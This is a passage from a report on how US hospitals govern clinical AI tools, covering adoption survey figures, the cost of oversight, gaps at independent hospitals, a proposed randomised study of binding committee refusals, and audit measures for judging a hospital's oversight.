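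Hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the AHA's 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate, and found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI and 73% used ambient documentation. The share using generative AI built into the patient record, the only kind that the 2024 analysis counted, rose from 31.5% to 61%.

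The published national figures on evaluation cover predictive models in 2024, before most hospitals had an AI scribe, and don't include scribes or record summarisers. AHA (2025) asked hospitals what share of their generative tools they had evaluated, but Richwine and colleagues report only on adoption. About 12% of hospitals now use generative AI but no predictive AI, so these hospitals may never have had to test a model before.

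### Surveys of executives

In a 2025 survey of finance officers at 233 health systems, nearly 70% reported some AI governance structure, up from 40% a year earlier (*Health system adoption of AI outpaces internal governance and strategy*, HFMA, 2025). HFMA, an association of healthcare finance staff, ran the survey with Eliciting Insights, a market research firm whose clients are investors and technology companies. HFMA's announcement names no outside sponsor. The two organisations sell the report, which includes profiles to help vendors understand how health systems buy.

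Only 18% of the health systems had a mature governance programme. HFMA (2025) defines this as a later-stage governance structure and a strategy that is complete or still evolving, so a health system can qualify even if nobody there has the power to refuse a tool. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, the governance groups' usual jobs were setting data policy, vetting vendors and finding new ones. Most of this work is done before a purchase.

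A smaller survey by KLAS Research and UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, found that 92% of organisations test outside vendors' tools before deployment, but only 44% have a dedicated platform for doing it. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes methods ranging from formal protocols to limited pilots. Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers* puts the sample at 27 leaders, so the 44% is about a dozen people. UPMC's announcement of the survey also promotes its own testing platform.

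Hospitals' AI inventories look much weaker than their committees. In Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), 29% of 182 hospital leaders said they had enforced policies on model inventories, tracking of model origins, and sign-offs. Another 48% were still drafting theirs. Only 22% were highly confident that they could produce a complete audit trail within 30 days. Black Book, a market research firm, describes itself as independent but doesn't report who paid for the survey.

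### What oversight costs

In Black Book Research's survey, the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT, quality and safety on AI governance. The figure was 2.3% for organisations with one or two facilities and 6.8% for the largest systems. These are probably rough guesses, because few hospitals have a budget line for AI oversight and much of the work falls to people with other jobs.

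The work involved gives a rough estimate of what oversight costs. Suppose a large health system has 100 AI tools in use, adds 30 a year, and has a committee of 25 people that meets every two weeks, as CommonSpirit's does.

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Committee meetings | One hour to meet and one to prepare, for 25 people, 26 times | 1,300 |
| Local validation and silent testing | 80 hours for each new tool | 2,400 |
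| Monitoring | One hour a month for each live tool | 1,200 |
| Renewals | The risk-based schedule described earlier | 310 |
| Total | | 5,210 |

That is about 2.6 full-time jobs, or perhaps $390,000 a year if each costs $150,000 including benefits. A system with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford it. People complain most about the committee, but it accounts for only a quarter of the hours.

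The estimate leaves out the time clinicians spend checking the tools' output. If 300 doctors each spend five minutes a day correcting AI-written notes over 220 working days, that adds 5,500 hours, more than everything in the table combined. Most health systems undercount this work, according to Black Book Market Research's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots*, a study of 228 executives and front-line staff. A health system that cuts back on testing may just shift the work to its doctors, whose time costs more than analysts' time.

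### Small, rural and independent hospitals

A small hospital with a $3 million budget for IT, quality and safety would have $69 000 for AI oversight at the median share of 2.3%. That pays for about half an analyst. But size turns out to matter less than whether a hospital belongs to a larger system. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, these shares had checked most or all of their models:

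| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |

The gap in accuracy testing is 9 percentage points between large and small hospitals, but 35 points between system members and independents. The second gap widened in a year, as the share of system members testing accuracy rose from 66% to 76% and the share of independents fell from 44% to 41%. A small hospital in a big system can use the parent's analysts or report the parent's tests as its own.

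Until recently, independent hospitals had some protection because they used less AI. In 2024, 37% of them used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in health systems. Generative AI is weakening that protection. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were still less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025, but the difference for generative AI was not statistically significant.

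According to HFMA, 70% of health systems without a mature programme relied on vendors, who have products to sell, for guidance on where to use AI.

A shared review service could help, mainly because hospitals could pool their data. As calculated earlier, measuring a sepsis alert's sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 246 cases. A hospital that sees 40 cases a year would need about six years to collect them, whatever its budget. Ten such hospitals could do it together in a little over seven months.

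Hospitals can also share vendor questionnaires, contract terms, test methods and the salary of an expert who understands them. The pooled result is an average, which could hide one hospital where the alert fails because its laboratory is slow, so each hospital still needs local checks and someone who can turn the tool off. If the shared reviewers approve a bad tool by mistake, all ten hospitals get it.

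*2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* (Melton, Trofholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the MN-AIR Hub, a statewide resource for health AI based at the University of Minnesota. Ten leaders from six health systems told the hub's researchers that vendors often supplied too little information to make a decision. The leaders wanted practical guidelines, staff training and dashboards of model performance. The hub plans to share research and materials on a website, which is useful but leaves each hospital to do its own testing. It hasn't reported any effect on patients.

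### Does any of this reduce harm?

No published study appears to have compared patient harm between hospitals whose committees can refuse a tool and those whose committees only advise, or between hospitals with and without a committee. AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) and Chang and colleagues both treat which frameworks better support effective oversight as an open question.

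*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found that most published frameworks make validation or evaluation a core part of governance. There is also good evidence that testing finds faults, as it did with the children's sepsis model. But a team with no committee above it could have run that silent test and acted on the result. Evidence is still lacking that bad tools are more likely to be kept out of use when someone has the power to say no.

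The closest thing to a comparison of hospitals with and without such oversight measures financial return. Black Book Research's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, which surveyed about 650 hospital leaders, found that hospitals with formal AI governance were more than twice as likely to see a return on investment within 12 months. Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* reports that programmes with dashboards and clear ownership saw a return in about 7.5 months, against 13.5 for those without. Governance may prevent bad purchases, or rich, well-run hospitals may tend to have both committees and profitable projects. These figures also don't measure harm, and a profitable tool can still hurt people.

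Hospitals that check their predictive models more thoroughly may be slower to adopt generative AI. In the 2024 survey, 40% of hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI, and another 40% planned to within a year. Among hospitals that did only one check, 61% were already using it. Ownership may explain part of this difference, because for-profit hospitals reported the most testing and only 6.5% of them had started using generative AI. The survey can't show whether waiting helped anyone.

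### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could recruit health systems whose AI committees only advise but that are willing to make the committees' refusals binding. They would randomly assign half to switch now and the rest to switch two years later. Wealth or good management would be unlikely to explain any difference between the groups at the end of the two years.

The obvious outcome to measure is harm to patients, but serious harm from AI is probably too rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

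n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. If binding refusals cut serious harm from 1 in 1,000 admissions to 1 in 2,000, n is about 47,000 admissions per group. At 15 minutes a chart, reading them all would take 23,500 hours. Counting incident reports would be cheaper but misleading, since better oversight probably leads staff to report more.

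Counting faulty tools would be much easier. Outside testers who don't know which group a system is in could check whether each tool performs on recent patients as well as the committee was told it would. If 30% of live tools fail under advisory committees and 15% fail under binding ones, the study would need about 118 tools in each group. That number has to rise because tools at the same health system tend to resemble each other. With ten tools per system and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, it rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 171, so eighteen systems in each group would be enough.

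The testers should also examine the tools that committees refused, because otherwise a committee that refused everything would get a perfect score. They should record how long good tools had to wait, because delays can do harm too. The study would still measure harm only indirectly, through faulty tools, and executives in the waiting group might start following advice more closely because they were being watched.

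### Measuring one hospital's oversight

A single hospital can't run that trial, but it can find out whether its own arrangements work. Internal auditors should do the counting, because a committee that did it would be evaluating its own work.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Live tools that passed a gate | Tools with a recorded approval for their current version and use, divided by all live tools the auditors can find |
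| Proposals refused or changed | Refusals, withdrawals and changes that affect safety, counted separately, divided by all proposals |
| Time to decision | Days from first submission to a recorded decision, for each risk tier |
| Advice overruled | Times someone went ahead against written advice, divided by times reviewers advised against a tool |
| Time from first signal to pause | Hours from the earliest warning in any log or complaint until the tool's output stopped |
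| Pauses rehearsed | High-risk tools that staff switched off in a drill in the past year, divided by all high-risk tools |

The first measure depends on what the auditors can find. If the inventory lists 80 tools and 76 have approvals, the score is 95%. If a search of invoices, network traffic and vendors' release notes turns up 20 more with no approval, the score falls to 76%, so hospitals that search harder will look worse. Most hospitals would probably find unapproved tools, since 72% of healthcare organisations have unapproved AI in use, according to *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026). Imprivata sells software that controls access to hospital systems, so it benefits from that finding.

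A low refusal rate may mean that the committee approves almost everything regardless of merit, or that it gives such good early advice that bad proposals never reach a vote. Auditors can compare first drafts with approved versions to see whether reviewers changed anything important, such as which patients the tool covers. A low rate can also be due to chance when there are few proposals. A committee that refuses one proposal in ten on average has about a 12% chance of refusing none out of 20. A high rate isn't necessarily better, because it could mean that nobody tells sponsors what the committee wants.

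A committee's average time to decision can look short because it leaves out hard cases that are still undecided. If a committee settles eight simple proposals in 20 days each and leaves two difficult ones undecided for 200, its average for completed decisions is 20 days. Auditors should list the open cases and their ages, and check whether the committee restarts the day count by returning forms as "incomplete". A committee can also meet a target such as Intermountain's 30 days by testing less.

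A year in which nobody overruled the reviewers may mean that executives respect their advice. It may also mean that the reviewers have learned to recommend whatever executives already want, or that they give their real opinions in unrecorded conversations. Auditors can ask reviewers privately whether they have held back an objection. A few overrulings with good written reasons are a better sign than none.

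A hospital can make the time from first signal to pause look shorter by starting the clock when the committee heard about the problem instead of when a nurse first complained. This measure also omits warnings that never led to a pause, which may include the worst failures. The auditors should pick some old complaints at random and find out what happened to each. They shouldn't expect every pause to have been necessary. By the earlier calculation, a 29% chance that a tool is harmful justifies switching it off, so a hospital whose pauses always turn out to be right is probably waiting too long.

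A drill for turning off an AI tool can show little about a real shutdown if it is held on a quiet day with the best analyst standing by. A better drill uses whoever is on call, excludes the engineer who installed the tool, and checks on the ward that the alerts have stopped. Even then, it tests only whether staff can turn the tool off, not whether a supervisor would dare to order it.
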